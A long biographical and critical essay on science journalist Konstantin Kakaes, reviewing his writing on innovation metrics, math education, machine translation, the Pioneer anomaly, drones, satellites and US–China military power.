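# Konstantin Kakaes: a science journalist's career, works and views on technology

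## From physics to The Economist and Slate, up to 2013

Konstantin Kakaes is a science journalist and editor who works mainly in the United States and writes about physics, mathematics, spaceflight and the politics of technology. He studied physics, became a journalist at the British weekly The Economist, and in 2011 began publishing sceptical essays on science and computing in the online magazine Slate. He now writes for Quanta Magazine, which covers mathematics and basic science, and much of his work from 2026 is about proofs found by AI.

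The short biographies agree on the outline of Kakaes's career but give only some of the dates. Kakaes studied physics at Harvard University, though none of them says when. According to the Wilson Center's *Konstantin Kakaes*, an undated speaker's page, Kakaes was on the staff of The Economist from 2002 to 2009, first covering science from London and then running the Mexico City bureau. The move to Mexico probably came in 2005, since MIT News' *12 journalists named Knight Fellows* (2009) put Kakaes there for the previous four years. The Knight Science Journalism Fellowship, a year of study at MIT for working journalists, ran through the academic year 2009–10, so the "2010" fellowship in The American Prospect's *Konstantin Kakaes* is the same one. Kakaes began a fellowship in international reporting at Johns Hopkins University in the fall of 2010 and later joined New America, on a date not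 recorded. Kakaes became an editor at MIT Technology Review around the beginning of 2019, judging from a staff memo reproduced in *Politico merges tech and cyber teams, hires deputy editor* (Roush, 2022), and started at Politico on January 19, 2022, according to the same memo. Talking Biz News reported the move to Quanta as senior editor in an undated notice, probably from the autumn of that year. By November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Konstantin Kakaes* gave the title as contributing writer.

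### The Slate essays of 2012

Kakaes held a fellowship at New America, a think tank in Washington, D.C., formerly called the New America Foundation. Together with Slate and Arizona State University, New America ran Future Tense, a project on how new technologies affect society, policy and culture. Kakaes published the resulting work in Slate, which lists nineteen of his pieces between September 2011 and October 2012, on subjects ranging from space debris to academic publishing.

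In his pieces on science policy, Kakaes repeatedly complains that people put numbers on innovation without any way of measuring it. In *Is Science Really Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2012), an open letter to a correspondent named Dan, he challenged the common claim that the pace of innovation is rising. Vijay Vaitheeswaran, a friend and former colleague at The Economist, had just written in a book that new ideas reach the market faster than ever. Kakaes countered that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in February 1876, and the first commercial lines were going in by April 1877. He admitted that anyone can cherry-pick such cases to support either side, which was more or less his point.

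Kakaes's anecdotes rest on an argument about what can usefully be added up. Temperature combines the motions of millions of molecules into one useful number because each molecule has a velocity. Kakaes says gross domestic product works for a similar reason, because a dollar of economic activity is the same as any other dollar. Patents and scientific papers have no such common unit, so counting them measures very little.

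The comparison with GDP is weaker than Kakaes acknowledged. To say how much an economy grew over thirty years, statisticians have to decide how much better a new computer is than an old one, which is the kind of judgement he thought nobody could make about inventions. And if nobody can measure the pace of science, it may be speeding up after all. But Kakaes was mostly trying to stop people from using rapid change as an excuse. Orson Swindle, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, had argued that technology now changes so quickly that antitrust policy hardly matters. Kakaes thought people liked to believe the present was unprecedented because it spared them from learning from the past or making hard choices.

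*What Economists Get Wrong About Science and Technology* (2012), which Slate published that May, is the stronger essay, because Kakaes followed one number back to its origin. Officials and economists like to say that Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1987, proved that technological innovation caused over 80 percent of American growth between 1909 and 1949. Solow's model can be written as

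Q = A(t) · f(K, L)

where Q is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A(t) stands for everything else that shifts output over time. An economist measures the growth of output, subtracts the part that more capital and more labour account for, and assigns the remainder to A. Solow called that remainder "technical change", and wrote on the first page of his paper that he meant any shift at all, better schooling and economic slowdowns included. Later writers read the phrase as meaning new gadgets. Kakaes called this "idea laundering": an admission of ignorance went through a few rounds of citation and came out as a proof.

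He found the same thing in *The Great Stagnation*, a 2011 bestseller in which the economist Tyler Cowen argued that technological progress was slowing. Cowen's main evidence on that point, Kakaes reported, was a paper by Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre. Huebner had taken a popular reference book with more than 7,000 discoveries in it, counted them by decade, and divided by world population. Bifocal glasses counted for one and so did movable type. (Cowen also argued from the slow growth of American family incomes, which this criticism leaves alone.)

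Kakaes wrote that it would take "a thick head indeed" to believe that new technologies have no economic value, but he argued that nobody can say how much they have, since nobody can inspect a world in which the internet never developed. His practical target was STAR METRICS, an Obama administration programme that used counts of patents and citations to measure the results of federal research spending. He warned that if citations are rewarded, researchers will cite for the sake of citing. He did not measure the harm, and said he could not do so without falling into the trap he was describing.

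The essay on teaching was more controversial. In *Why Johnny Can’t Add Without a Calculator*, Kakaes (2012) argued that classroom technology was doing to mathematics what industrial farming had done to food. The essay's hero is Vern Williams, a middle-school teacher in Virginia who fought to keep his blackboard and taught from decades-old algebra books. Williams compared practice in fractions and factoring to a basketball player's foul shots. From this, Kakaes drew his central claim that students come to understand concepts only by becoming fluent in calculation.

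Much of the essay reviews evidence. A study ordered by Congress and published in 2007 tested 16 reading and mathematics software packages, which experts had picked from 160 entries, and found no measurable effect on test scores. Kakaes found familiar faults in studies that did report gains. One company's survey of research on graphing calculators included a paper's good results on a specially made test but left out the paper's null result on a traditional exam. Another study compared pupils taking algebra online with pupils taking no algebra at all. He also tried a program called Cognitive Tutor, which rejected his answer of 93.7 cm for the width of a doorframe because the expected answer was 93.723.

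The evidence does not fully support the thesis, though. Kakaes said near the top of the piece that technology was undermining American education, but conceded well into it that serious research "also doesn't demonstrate any harm". His remaining argument is about opportunity cost. Money and attention went to whiteboards while, in a Michigan State University study, teachers without a specialization in mathematics got only half the questions right on the material they were supposed to teach. Hung-Hsi Wu, a Berkeley mathematician whose summer classes Kakaes admired, could train just 25 to 30 teachers a year.

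Kakaes warned that a child who multiplies 37 by 41 on a calculator understands only a black box. A calculus teacher replied in Slate that American scores had risen over the two decades in which calculators became standard, and that pupils with weak arithmetic could now learn what a derivative is and what it is for. He added that schools had long since stopped teaching square roots by hand and nobody minded, so the two sides disagreed only about where to draw the line. That seems right, and it is a stronger argument than the rising scores, which prove little because tests, teaching and pupils also changed. Kakaes responded on June 29 with *Learning Math From Software Is Like Learning Parenting Skills From Second Life*.

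Kakaes had feared that he was "shouting into the wind", and schools did keep adopting the technology. By 2025, according to Education Next (2025), surveys showed that 94 percent of American schoolchildren had a school-issued device, and the practice platform IXL claimed 95 of the top 100 districts as users. The objections have shifted a little since. Two professors, Kavanagh and Danielson, granted in Fortune (2026) that adaptive software gives pupils individual instruction, but warned that children who click through lessons alone never hear how their classmates think. Kakaes had also predicted that software would not be smart enough to teach soon, partly because one question leads to another and rigid programs cannot follow. That reason no longer holds, because large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text that answer in ordinary language, can take follow-up questions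 in any order. His other reason, that a child needs a teacher who cares, doesn't depend on how good the software is.

### Machine translation

Slate published *Why Computers Still Can't Translate Languages Automatically* on May 11, 2012, and it also ran in the Daily Herald as *Why computers still aren’t good at translating languages*. It begins with a demonstration in an office in Arlington, Virginia. Speaking English into a tablet, Rachael asked Aziz to introduce her to the village elder. The first attempt failed. On the second, the machine translated Aziz's Pashto reply as "Yes, I can introduce myself to you."

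The software came from TransTac, a five-year speech-to-speech translation project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The project ended in 2011. Mari Maeda, who ran it, put the final accuracy at about 80 percent, though the essay does not define accuracy. A few dozen people tried the system in Iraq and Afghanistan, and none wanted to keep it. DARPA then spent more than $80 million on a successor, BOLT. Kakaes thought this a relative bargain because the Defense Department had spent nearly $700 million in one year on a single contract for human interpreters.

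TransTac used statistical machine translation, the standard method at the time. Programmers had tried for decades to write rules for translating one language into another. The statistical method instead derives the rules from large collections of texts that people have already translated, such as the proceedings of the European Union in 23 languages. DARPA had no such collection for checkpoints and house searches, so it made one by recording about 50 American troops and 50 Arabic speakers acting out scenes in California.

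A program first has to line up each sentence with its translation, and one slip can spoil everything after it. Then it links words and phrases across each pair, although words rarely match one to one and their order differs. With enough text the accidental links wash out and the real ones remain. Separately, the program learns from ordinary text in the target language which strings of words are likely. To translate a foreign sentence f, it looks for the English sentence e that makes this product as large as possible:

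P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability that e is good English, and P(f | e) is the probability of the foreign sentence f given e. A fluent sentence with the wrong content has a low P(f | e), and a jumble of words with the right content has a low P(e).

Bonnie Dorr, a computer scientist then managing language research at DARPA, told Kakaes that by 2012 each new batch of paired text was improving translation less than the last. Researchers had added grammar, matching verbs to verbs and nouns to nouns, which seemed to help. They hoped to add meaning next. For example, "Every man admires some woman" may be about one woman whom all men admire, or about a different woman for each man. A program that first recorded this ambiguity could then use the context to choose a phrasing in Arabic. But that required sentences labelled for meaning, and FrameNet, one of the oldest databases of such sentences,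 had only 170,000, labelled by hand.

Kakaes thought the deeper trouble was that nobody could say, cheaply and automatically, whether a translation was any good. The usual yardstick was BLEU, a score devised at IBM that compares the machine's output with a human translation of the same text. It uses four fractions: the share of the machine's single words that also occur in the human version, and the same share for phrases of two, three and four words. The score is

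BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the four fractions and BP is a penalty for output shorter than the human version.

Two sentences in the essay, both translated from the same Chinese, show what goes wrong. Philipp Koehn, a prominent researcher in the field, had asked readers to choose between "Israel is in charge of the security at this airport" and "Israeli officials are responsible for airport security". If the ten-word sentence is the human reference for scoring the seven-word one, only "airport" and "security" match, so p₁ is 2/7. None of the six two-word phrases occurs in the reference, so p₂, p₃ and p₄ are all zero, and so is the whole score. Swapping the roles changes p₁ to 2/10 and leaves the score at zero.

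If "hotel" replaces "airport" in the ten-word sentence, nine of ten words still match the original, as do eight of nine pairs, seven of eight triples and six of seven four-word phrases. The product of these fractions is 0.6, and its fourth root is about 0.88, close to the maximum of 1, even though the translation names the wrong building. In practice researchers compute BLEU over a whole set of test sentences, which reduces the effect of such errors, but the score still measures wording. Kakaes granted that it was useful because it was consistent. DARPA's alternative was to have a person count how many words needed changing before the machine's version meant the same as the reference, but that was too slow for tuning a program.

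Language Hat's *More on Machine Translation* praised Kakaes for stressing the difficulties without dismissing machine translation altogether. The commenters were more critical. One complained, fairly, that the essay mixed trivial problems with deep ones, since spotting the football club in "Manchester United states" is routine name recognition, nothing like the puzzle about men and women. The same commenter said of the conclusion that anyone who could judge meaning automatically would probably have solved translation itself.

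The essay concludes that the fundamental difficulty is judging whether meaning has come across, having already said that it is hard to improve what one cannot assess. This was wrong as a forecast of what would hold up progress. From the mid-2010s neural networks, and later large language models, learned to translate far better than the systems of 2012 by repeatedly predicting the next word, without anyone first having to build a way to judge meaning. The claim has held up rather well as a description of evaluation. Researchers now train neural networks to imitate human ratings, and these networks assess translations better than BLEU does. Yet the organisers of the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation's yearly contest, which had 60 systems and 30 language pairs, still had professional annotators mark the errors for half of the pairs.

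The other claim is that a working translation system would mystify its own makers almost as much as the village elder. This was a good prediction. Engineers know how they train a language model, but they do not write the procedure it ends up with, and have to investigate it afterwards. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, from March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how one of its models completes a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that the model used the same internal components for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, and separate ones to determine the output language. This is oddly close to the plan Kakaes described in 2012, of representing the meaning first and then rendering it, although nobody designed the model to work that way. Researchers can therefore explain some of what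 these models do, but Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The Pioneer Detectives

While writing these essays, Kakaes also worked on a short book about a puzzle in spacecraft navigation. The online literary magazine The Millions published *The Pioneer Detectives: Did a Distant Spacecraft Prove Einstein and Newton Wrong?* on July 15, 2013, as a 65-page ebook priced at $2.99. Kakaes interviewed scientists for the book and visited NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California.

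NASA launched Pioneer 10 and Pioneer 11 in 1972 and 1973 to visit the outer planets. As they travelled on, both slowed slightly more than the Sun's gravity could explain. The blogger Jason Kottke, in *posts about Pioneer Anomaly*, quotes an extra acceleration towards the Sun of 8.74 ± 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, less than a ten-billionth of gravity at the Earth's surface. The distance lost grows with the square of the time, from about 435 kilometres after one year to about 390,000 after thirty, roughly the distance to the Moon. The Planetary Society's *The Pioneer Anomaly* gives a yearly figure of 5,000 kilometres, which is right only as an average over the first eleven or twelve years.

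In *NASA's Good Old Days* (2013), a companion piece in Slate, Kakaes wrote that John Anderson, a scientist at the laboratory, first suspected the anomaly in the early 1980s and announced it with colleagues in 1998. The newer Voyager probes could not settle the matter because a force this small would have been undetectable on them. The Pioneers kept steady by spinning, so navigators could track them precisely enough to see it. Kakaes also argued in the article that the real division inside NASA was between exploration and the "aimless technological bloat" of the space shuttle, rather than between crewed and uncrewed flights.

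According to The Space Review's *The Pioneer Detectives*, the possible explanations were that something on board was pushing the craft, such as a leaking thruster or heat from the nuclear generators, or that the law of gravity needed changing. The book follows Anderson and Slava Turyshev, a Russian physicist who joined the laboratory and the search. Engineers at the Aerospace Corporation analysed the data independently and got a similar result, which made a software error unlikely. NASA would not fund recovering the old tracking data, so members of the Planetary Society, a group of space enthusiasts, paid to save it.

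Heat explained the anomaly. Infrared light carries momentum, so a craft that radiates more of it in one direction gets a small push in the other. Matson, in *Pioneer Spacecraft Warmth Takes Heat off Relativity*, reported the researchers' comparison to headlights pushing back on a car. For a craft of 570 pounds (about 258 kilograms), the anomaly amounts to a force of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ newtons. Multiplying that force by the speed of light gives the power of a beam that would produce it, about 68 watts. The generators gave off about 2,500 watts of heat at launch, so an imbalance of less than 3 percent, directed away from the Sun, would be enough.

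Turyshev and colleagues published a detailed thermal model in 2012 that accounted for the whole anomaly. They had also assembled 23 years of data from Pioneer 10, compared with 11 in earlier work, and the longer record suggested that the acceleration was fading. That fits decaying plutonium better than a flaw in the law of gravity, whose effect presumably would not fade. Astronomy's *How the Pioneer anomaly was solved* treats the question as settled.

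The Politico memo of 2022 described this as a book "on failure in scientific discovery". The failure was unusual because Anderson had measured something real, and the error was an incomplete account of where the heat went. By then the puzzle had produced close to 1,000 papers and whole careers, according to Popular Science's *The Pioneer Anomaly, a 30-Year-Old Cosmic Mystery, May Be Resolved At Last*. The publisher's announcement described the book's theme as how scientific knowledge "gets made and unmade".

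The Space Review called the book fascinating even for readers who knew the ending, and praised the writing. Kryza (2013) was warmer still in *Pioneer 10's Quirky Path Through Space Poses Compelling Mystery For Physicists*, but several phrases of praise follow the publisher's own description almost word for word, so they count for less. Kakaes also gave a podcast interview, Slate's *A Mystery From the Interstellar Gloom* (2013), about what scientists do when a discovery goes against what they believe about gravity. Anderson, who had retired by the time the book came out, had not accepted the thermal explanation and still thought some exotic physics was at work.

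## Drones: their history and civilian uses, 2014 to 2016

After the Pioneer book, Kakaes spent much of his time at New America on drones. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, steered by a person using remote control, by automatic systems, or by both. He published a history of military drones in 2014 and edited a guide to civilian ones in 2015.

### From Anvil to the Predator

*From Orville Wright to September 11* (2014), Kakaes's chapter in the Cambridge University Press collection *Drone Wars*, is a history of drones. It opens on the evening of August 12, 1944, with Colonel Elliott Roosevelt, the US president's son, flying high above the countryside near the Suffolk coast of England. He was one of many senior officers who had come to watch the first mission of Operation Anvil, the US Navy's plan to use drones against German targets that ordinary bombing had failed to destroy.

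The drones were B-24 Liberator bombers converted to fly by remote control. They could not take off remotely, so pilots got each one into the air before controllers in a second aircraft, the mother ship, took over. An early television camera in the drone sent the controllers pictures from as far as fifty miles away. The pilots were supposed to parachute out, and the controllers would then fly the bomber, packed with explosives, into its target. A related Army programme, Aphrodite, had flown three missions with converted B-17s in the previous week. Those missions had gone badly, but the Navy's controls were more sophisticated.

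Kakaes opens by writing that "even before they worked well, drones changed the course of American history". Joseph Kennedy Jr., John F. Kennedy's elder brother, was piloting the first Anvil drone when it blew up in the air, killing him and his co-pilot, Wilford Willy, before they could get out. The family had expected Joseph to go into politics, and after his death that expectation passed to John.

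The claim works as an opening, though Kakaes would probably have challenged it if an economist had made it. In 2012 he objected that nobody can observe a world in which the internet never developed, and the same is true of a world in which that bomber held together. Anvil does support a smaller claim, that by 1944 engineers could steer an aircraft remotely in mid-flight but still needed people on board at the start.

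The chapter's subtitle is *What the History of Drone Technology Says About Its Future*, and that history began before Anvil. Orville Wright advised on the Kettering Bug, a small pilotless biplane that the US Army tested in 1918. A gyroscope held its heading. When a counter reached a preset number of engine turns, the engine stopped, the wings came off and the body fell with its explosives. Nobody could correct the course after launch, so a change in the wind could make it miss.

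Cruise missiles solved that problem for aircraft that never come back. Early Tomahawks measured the height of the ground beneath them, compared the sequence with a stored map and corrected their course. A reconnaissance drone has to send back what it sees and preferably return. Israel showed the value of such drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1982. Decoy drones led Syrian crews to switch on their radars while other drones watched the missile batteries with cameras, and Israeli forces then destroyed most of the batteries.

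Abraham Karem, an engineer who had worked on Israeli aircraft, emigrated to California and designed drones that could stay in the air for a day or more. His company failed, and General Atomics later acquired its designs. The CIA flew the Gnat 750, which was based on them, over Bosnia in 1994. It had no satellite link, so a crewed aircraft had to circle within range and relay the pictures. The Predator, which reached the Balkans in 1995, sent its video by satellite, and that later allowed crews to fly it from another continent. The US Air Force test-fired a missile from a Predator in February 2001. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan in October, within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

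The Predator was a slow propeller aeroplane, and an engineer of 1944 would have understood almost all of its airframe. The changes since then were mostly in the navigation, cameras and radio link. Judging by this history, electronics are a better guide to the next drone than aircraft design.

### From photographs to a claim on land

Kakaes edited New America's *Drones and Aerial Observation* (2015), a primer on civilian drones for pilots, regulators and general readers, and wrote four of its ten chapters. The book's opening history similarly explains how satellite positioning, miniature gyroscopes and cheap digital cameras together turned small drones into powerful mapping tools.

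The book is mainly about property. According to New America, most people in the world lack clear and secure rights to land and other assets, partly because of political and social breakdown and partly because information is lacking. Drones can help only with the lack of information. Omidyar Network, which helped fund the book, lists Humanity United as the other backer in its announcement, *Drones and Aerial Observation*. Omidyar Network is the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. It also financed other work on property rights, so a book that presented land claims as partly an information problem suited its programme.

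Faine Greenwood wrote the practical chapters, which run from planning a route to the software that builds three-dimensional models. The geometry is simple. The width of ground that one pixel covers is

g = p × H / f

where p is the width of a pixel on the camera's sensor, H is the drone's height and f is the focal length of the lens. Take a pocket camera with pixels 1.9 micrometres wide and a 5.2 mm lens. From 100 metres up, each pixel covers about 3.7 cm of ground, and a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels covers about 146 by 110 metres.

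Tall things lean outwards in any one such picture, so it can't yet serve as a map. A roof 5 metres high and 50 metres to one side of the point directly below the camera appears 2.6 metres too far out, which is enough to put a house on the neighbour's land. The remedy is to take many overlapping pictures. If each overlaps the next by 80 percent and neighbouring flight lines overlap by 60 percent, the drone takes a picture every 22 metres along lines 58 metres apart. Covering a square kilometre then takes about 780 photographs, and an average spot on the ground appears in about twelve of them.

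Software finds the same spot in several photographs and works out where the camera was for each. The lines of sight from those positions cross at the spot, which gives its location and height. Millions of such points form a model of the surface, which the program can use to redraw the photographs as if everything were seen from directly above.

The map may still be out of place, because the drone's satellite receiver can be off by several metres. Surveyors correct this by laying out marked targets, measuring their positions with a much more accurate receiver and fitting the map to them. A land registry needs this step to fit the map beside others, but two neighbours arguing over a strip between their fields may not, since the error tends to shift the whole map together.

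Most of the flight is automatic. The operator draws the area on a screen, software plans the flight lines, and the autopilot flies them and triggers the camera. A person still chooses what to photograph and monitors the flight in case something goes wrong.

To turn the map into a claim, residents mark their boundaries on it, get their neighbours to agree and take the result to an official or a court. Greenwood describes drone mapmakers in Indonesia, Albania and Guyana, and a team at Peru's Ministry of Culture. Persuading the official is the weakest step, because a photograph can show a fence and a ploughed field but not who has the right to be there, and a government that doesn't want to recognise a village's claim can ignore even a good map. A mining company can also use the same picture to plan around the people who live there.

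Two years later, Land Lines' *The Drone Revolution* (2017) described drones as "quickly becoming an essential tool" for securing land rights in developing countries, and reported that surveyors were using them from Latin America to South Asia. This supports the primer's expectation that mapmakers would adopt drones. The number of drones in use does not show whether more people now hold secure title as a result.

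### The UN's drones in Congo

Kakaes was more guarded about using drones to protect human rights. One of his chapters sets out the limits of drones for this purpose, including the trade-offs between drone and satellite imagery. The best commercial satellite pictures of 2015 had pixels about 31 cm wide, each covering the area of around 70 of the pocket camera's pixels. A drone can also fly beneath cloud. But someone has to bring it within range, often into a country whose government or militias do not want it there, whereas a satellite can pass over without permission.

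For the last chapter, Kakaes reported from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the UN had its largest peacekeeping operation and war had gone on in the east for nearly twenty years. The UN had introduced unarmed surveillance drones there in December 2013. American contractors flew the Italian drones to watch armed groups. UN News' *UN launches unmanned surveillance aircraft to better protect civilians* (2013) reported that Hervé Ladsous, the head of UN peacekeeping, said at the launch in Goma that it was the first time a peacekeeping mission had used such an advanced tool.

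ADF's *The Democratic Republic of the Congo Serves as a Testing Ground* (2018) describes five Falco aircraft, each with a wingspan of 7 metres, a range of 150 kilometres and an endurance of 14 hours. If all five flew once a day, with no allowance for repairs or weather, they would provide 70 hours of flight, or an average of just under three aircraft in the air around the clock. A circle with a radius of 150 kilometres covers about 70,700 square kilometres, roughly 3 percent of Congo.

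Even that circle is too big for three drones to watch. If each flew at 150 kilometres an hour with a camera that covered a strip one kilometre wide, they would need six and a half days to cover the circle once, and an armed group can cross a valley in a night. The drones are therefore useful mainly for checking places that somebody has already reported, so they depend on villagers, patrols and telephones.

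Ladsous told the magazine that real-time pictures let peacekeepers act "more quickly and more decisively". ADF's example, a search and rescue operation, supports this, but the conditions were favourable. The mission's drone team worked with a Uruguayan river unit whose small speedboats were nearby and whose crews were already practising with the drone operators. In a forest without roads, a commander may see an attack live but be unable to reach it.

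### Who controls the air above a field

The primer's companion website had a database of drone projects and, according to New America, the first comprehensive compilation of the world's drone regulations. Kakaes had written about the American rules a month earlier in Washington Monthly's *Why is America Losing the Commercial drone Wars?* (2015). He reported that companies such as Airware could not sell many of their products in the United States because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been slow to write the rules. The agency had published draft rules for small drones that February, after years of missed deadlines.

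Kakaes seems to have had some doubts about the usual explanation. In a passage reproduced in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why Is America Losing the Commercial Drone Wars?*, he wrote that the delay "seems like" a classic case of incompetent bureaucracy and that conservatives "certainly see it that way", then quoted one of them, the institute's own Marc Scribner. The FAA's rules took effect in August 2016, allowing commercial flights by daylight, below 400 feet and within the pilot's sight. Airware still closed in 2018, by which time the Chinese manufacturer DJI dominated the market, so slow rules may have hurt American companies but were not their only problem.

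Many people's first objection to drones is that someone will use one to look into their garden. Brookings' *Drones and Aerial Surveillance* proposed extending property rights upwards so that landowners could exclude aircraft from the air up to 350 feet above their land. Brookings expected this to deal with most of the harms drones might cause, and preferred it to requiring warrants specifically for drones.

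The law firm Wiley argued against a fixed line of this kind in *Clearing the Air*, after the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, had rejected one. Wiley said that courts and legislators settled the question for crewed aircraft more than fifty years ago. The law protects landowners from flights that unduly interfere with their use of the land, but gives them no automatic right to keep everyone out of the air above it.

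With a ceiling of 400 feet and private columns of airspace up to 350, a drone crossing other people's land without permission would have a layer 50 feet deep to fly in. The columns would not protect much privacy either, since a camera above a public road can film sideways over a hedge. Brookings added limits on prolonged surveillance and rules for how long police may keep the recordings, which address privacy more directly.

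A right of exclusion would also hinder the mapping that the primer encourages. A mapping flight at 100 metres (about 330 feet) would pass through the private column of air above every plot on its route, so the pilot would need each owner's consent. But ownership is disputed in the places where a map would help most. A plantation company accused of taking village land could refuse to let the villagers photograph it. An exception for mapping disputed land would fix this, but it would also give anyone who wanted to fly over a neighbour's land a reason to start a dispute.

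### Armed drones since

Kakaes appears to have taken no public position on whether governments should use armed drones, or on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

Armed drones have since spread far beyond the Predator. Rindsberg recounts in *Drone Wars (We're Losing)* that in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia under false roofs and launched them there, and Israel opened its war on Iran with drones from a base hidden inside that country. Ukraine's were first-person-view drones, which send a camera picture to a distant pilot who flies them into the target. This is the Anvil plan with far smaller aircraft that can take off with no one on board. Such drones also rely on miniature gyroscopes and cheap digital cameras, two of the parts that, according to the primer, made small drones useful for maps.

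Drones are also beginning to operate without human pilots. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports that autonomous killer drones are regularly used on battlefields in Ukraine, and that the US military announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026. It also mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto a soldier's face and fires. An earlier Founders Pledge report cited an estimate that AI could bring the cost of killing one person in war below $400, and the charity now considers Ukraine's drones almost that cheap.

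## Editing and writing at MIT Technology Review and Politico, 2019 to 2022

From 2019 until early 2022 Kakaes worked mostly on other people's articles. As a commissioning editor at MIT Technology Review, a bimonthly magazine, he commissioned and edited long features for the print edition. He then became deputy editor of Politico's technology and cybersecurity team, under Heidi Vogt. The memo that Roush reproduced lists online speech, antitrust, election interference and ransomware among the subjects Politico covered. The articles he edited are poor evidence of his own opinions, because an editor helps writers make their own case and may well commission an article he thinks is wrong.

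His opinions are easier to find in the ten articles he wrote or co-wrote for MIT Technology Review between June 2019 and February 2020. One was a news item on NASA's plan to fly a drone on Titan, Saturn's largest moon. In another, he argued that two baseball teams should not have fired their managers over the use of technology to steal opponents' signs. Most of the longer pieces deal with forecasts, his own or other people's.

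### Apollo and the satellites

The magazine devoted its July/August 2019 issue to space, fifty years after Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. Kakaes wrote the opening essay, *What Neil Armstrong got wrong* (2019), titled *In the shadow of Apollo* in the print edition of MIT Technology Review (2019). Armstrong had called his first step on the Moon a small one for a man and a giant leap for mankind. Kakaes thought this was backwards, because the landing changed Armstrong's life forever but did little to change human society in the long run.

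Kakaes borrowed the historian Roger Launius's comparison of President Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon with the pharaohs' decision to build the pyramids. Apollo employed 400,000 people at its peak and pushed the technology of its time to its limits. It depended on managing many connected engineering improvements well, and needed no scientific revolution. So people who ask why a country that can put a man on the Moon can't end poverty are comparing an engineering problem with a political one. The Manhattan Project employed 125,000 people and cost about a quarter as much as Apollo, but Kakaes thought the atomic bomb had changed the world far more.

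Gideon Lichfield, the magazine's editor in chief, drew a slightly different lesson in his letter introducing the issue, where he wrote that Apollo's most important legacy was teaching people to manage gigantic engineering projects. Kakaes wrote that modern aeroplanes and computers work for the same reasons that Apollo did, but "not because of Apollo". Kakaes's version is more careful, though he passed over the best case for Apollo's influence, computer chips. In the early 1960s the programme bought a large share of the integrated circuits made in the United States, when few other customers would pay for them. The Air Force's Minuteman missile soon used them too, so the industry would probably have grown without Apollo, perhaps a little later.

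In Kakaes's view, it was satellites that had changed life on Earth. There were 116 in orbit on the day of the landing and more than 2,100 when he wrote, and taxi apps, dating apps and drone strikes relied on them. Only 558 people had ever been in orbit. He explained this by saying that engineers can shrink a satellite but not a person, so human spaceflight would stay rare as long as launches were expensive.

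*The number of satellites orbiting Earth could quintuple in the next decade*, a companion piece he wrote with Tate Ryan-Mosley and Erin Winick, implied a total of about 10,000 by 2029. The actual total passed that level years early. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who catalogues objects in orbit, counted 16,810 active satellites on September 17, 2026 (*Space Statistics*, 2026), more than eight times the 2019 figure. Other counts differ by up to about a thousand. Space Daily's *At the start of 2019, fewer than 2,000 active satellites circled Earth* (2026) gave 15,711 for June, and azmth's *How Many Satellites Are in Orbit?* (2026) gave 16,931 for late November, alongside a European Space Agency estimate of about 15,800.

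Two thirds of these satellites belong to Starlink, the internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Without Starlink the total would be about 5,700, less than three times the 2019 figure. The companion piece reported that SpaceX had launched 60 Starlinks and planned about 12,000 by 2027, or 1,500 a year. But the same article forecast that all operators together would launch at most 1,100 satellites a year by 2025. The three writers, or whoever supplied their forecast, must have discounted SpaceX's plan. That was reasonable given Musk's record on deadlines, but this time he nearly kept to the schedule, with 11,114 working Starlinks in McDowell's count.

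Kakaes was right that satellites would multiply while astronauts stayed rare. Roughly a hundred more people have reached orbit since 2019, and four flew around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II mission in April 2026, but nobody has landed there since 1972. His explanation has held up less well, because satellites have become heavier. The first Starlinks weighed a little over 200 kilograms each, and by McDowell's figures the average is now about 550. SpaceX could afford the extra weight because it reuses its rockets. Cheaper launches should have made it easier to send people too, so the shortage of astronauts may have more to do with how little they can do in orbit that anyone will pay for.

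### The US lead over China

In October 2019 Kakaes wrote in *The limits of Chinese military power* that the American military had no equal in its ability to project power around the world, and "that's not about to ...". Projecting power means sending forces far from home and keeping them fighting there.

His first reason was that the United States had outspent China for decades. In 2018 the United States spent $649 billion on its military and China about $250 billion, up from about $20 billion thirty years before. If Chinese spending grew at a steady percentage rate, it totaled about $2.7 trillion over those thirty years, which the United States would spend in just over four years at its 2018 rate. Kakaes argued that the resulting American advantage was in ships, aircraft, satellites and training, since China had slightly more people in uniform. He also counted more than 800 American bases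 abroad and three Chinese ones, in Djibouti, Tajikistan and Cambodia.

He gave most weight to aircraft carriers, which let American forces strike almost anywhere. Some experts feared that China could sink the carriers, but Kakaes relied on Loren Thompson of the Lexington Institute, who said they were hard to find and to sink. Kakaes did not mention that the institute takes money from defence contractors, although he ended the article by urging scepticism about calls for higher military spending.

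Thompson's argument about finding carriers depends on how old the attacker's information is. A carrier moves at about 55 kilometres an hour. If half an hour passes between a satellite picture and a missile's arrival, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. More satellites mean more frequent pictures, and halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter. Kakaes had written about the coming boom in satellites four months earlier, but did not consider how it might affect carriers. By 2025 the US Space Force counted more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of reconnaissance.

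The United States has kept its worldwide military lead so far. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put military spending in 2024 at $997 billion for the United States and an estimated $314 billion for China, a wider gap than in Kakaes's figures. China commissioned its third aircraft carrier in November 2025, when the United States had eleven. Sweeney (2020), in *Assessing Chinese maritime power*, also warned against overestimating China's navy, citing outdated designs, untested technology and geographic constraints.

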